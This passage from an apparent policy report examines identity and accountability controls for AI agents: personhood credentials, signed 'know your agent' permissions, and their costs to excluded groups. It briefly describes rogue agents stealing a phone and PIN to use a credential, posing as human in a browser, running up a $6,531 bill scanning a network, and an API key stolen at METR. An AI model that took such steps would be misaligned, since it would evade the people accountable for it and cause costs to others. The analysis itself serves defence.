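Good evidence shows that these controls catch some fraudulent accounts. ABN AMRO found dozens after noticing one suspicious application, and Anthropic linked thousands through what the accounts did after sign-up. These cases can't show what share of fraudulent accounts the controls catch, because nobody knows how many remain undetected.

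In 2025, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England published results from Project Hertha, which simulated payments between bank accounts. Because the data was simulated, the designers knew which accounts were criminal and could measure how many were found. Analysing payments across the whole system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts than they found alone, and 26% more when the patterns of crime were new to them. These gains are useful but modest, and real criminals can change their behaviour in response to monitoring.

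Regulators are moving toward continuous customer checks. In *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, Díaz Santos (2026), whose company sells monitoring software, argues that proposed US rules and the new EU standards both call for them. But a legal duty to keep checking customers doesn't show that the checks work.

### Tying agents to accountable people

Firms can also continuously monitor an agent's account, but this doesn't show whether a person is responsible for the agent. Two kinds of proposal use signed credentials to try to establish that.

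*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person's phone can later use the credential to prove to a website that they passed this check. The phone gives each website a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone, but each can recognise a person who tries to open a second account.

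The proof applies to the person who enrolled and can't show whether a human is using the account now. Someone can open an account and hand it to an AI agent. An agent that gains control of the phone and its PIN can also use the credential without the owner's permission, at least until the owner notices and the issuer cancels it.

Limiting each person to one credential works better against large groups of accounts than against single accounts. If people charged $1,000 each to lend a credential, someone would pay $1 million to open 1,000 accounts on one website, but only $1,000 to open one. The limit also applies to each issuer separately, so a website that accepts credentials from five issuers might let one person open five accounts.

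"Know your agent" schemes let the agent admit what it is. South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggested extending the systems people already use to log in to websites. A typical purchase might work like this:

1. The customer proves their identity to a login provider.
2. The customer signs a permission that names the agent and sets limits, such as $100 of computing from one company before Friday.
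3. The agent sends the permission to the company and signs its request with its own key.
4. The company checks both signatures, the limits, and whether the customer has cancelled the permission.

Payment companies are developing similar systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" to record what a customer has authorised an agent to buy.

A permission like this could have prevented the $6,531 bill that the agent ran up while scanning a hobby network, if the cloud provider had enforced a limit before each rental. It could also have reduced the loss from METR's stolen API key, because a copied permission can't be used without the agent's own key.

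The signatures can't show that the customer understood the permission or that the agent will stay honest. The main credentials fail in similar ways:

| Credential | What it proves | If the person cooperates | If an agent steals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity wallet | A government issued these details to this phone | The person approves requests for someone else | With the phone and PIN, it can pose as the owner |
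| Personhood credential | Someone enrolled as a unique person with this issuer | The person opens an account and hands it over | It can open an account under the owner's pseudonym |
| Agent permission | Someone with the customer's key authorised this agent within these limits | The person signs a broad permission for a harmful agent | With only the agent's key, it can act within the limits; with the customer's key, it can write new ones |

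Accomplices are a more serious problem for personhood credentials than for signed permissions. An accomplice who signs a permission in their own name leaves evidence that investigators can use, which may deter some people. An accomplice with a personhood credential risks less, because the website has only a pseudonym and can't identify them to the police, though it can ban them.

A rogue agent also has no reason to identify itself as one. It could open a website in an ordinary browser and pretend to be human. A "know your agent" scheme stops this only if the website requires every customer to prove either that they are human or that they have permission to act for a human.

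### Who bears the cost?

Stricter checks exclude some honest people. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official identification. Others have a document but no recent phone, or no phone of their own.

The NIST standard suggests using trusted referees, who are trained staff, to help people whom the normal process rejects, such as homeless people, disaster victims and people with little credit history. A provider can also let someone who has passed the same level of check vouch for the applicant. These options are humane but slow, and fraudsters can use them too. The standard therefore requires referees to learn the signs of forgery and coercion, and providers to record each decision.

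Error rates also vary between demographic groups. In NIST tests published in 2019, the false match rates of many face-matching algorithms differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. People in groups with higher false match rates are easier to impersonate. In a US government study of five commercial remote identity checks, one wrongly rejected about 10% of people, with no clear difference between groups, while another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often.

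Under the 2025 standard, no group's error rate may be more than 25% worse than the overall rate. If face matching wrongly rejects 0.6% of all users, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any group. The limit is demanding, but it covers only biometric software, so a group whose members are less likely to have a passport could still face more refusals overall.

Storing identity data creates another risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. Victims can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. The EU's February draft would have required firms to keep time-stamped copies of what they verified remotely, including images and video. Those copies help investigators but also increase the amount of data that could be stolen.

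Signed credentials can reduce this risk. A shop that only needs to know that a customer is an adult can accept a signed proof of age without seeing an identity document. A bank gains less, because the law requires it to know the customer's name.

People also lose anonymity if more services demand identification. A whistleblower or someone hiding from an abusive partner may have a good reason to use an AI model or rent a server without giving their name. Personhood credentials would protect them better than passport checks, as long as the issuer can't see where they use the credential. But the same protection would hide a criminal who lent a credential to an AI agent.
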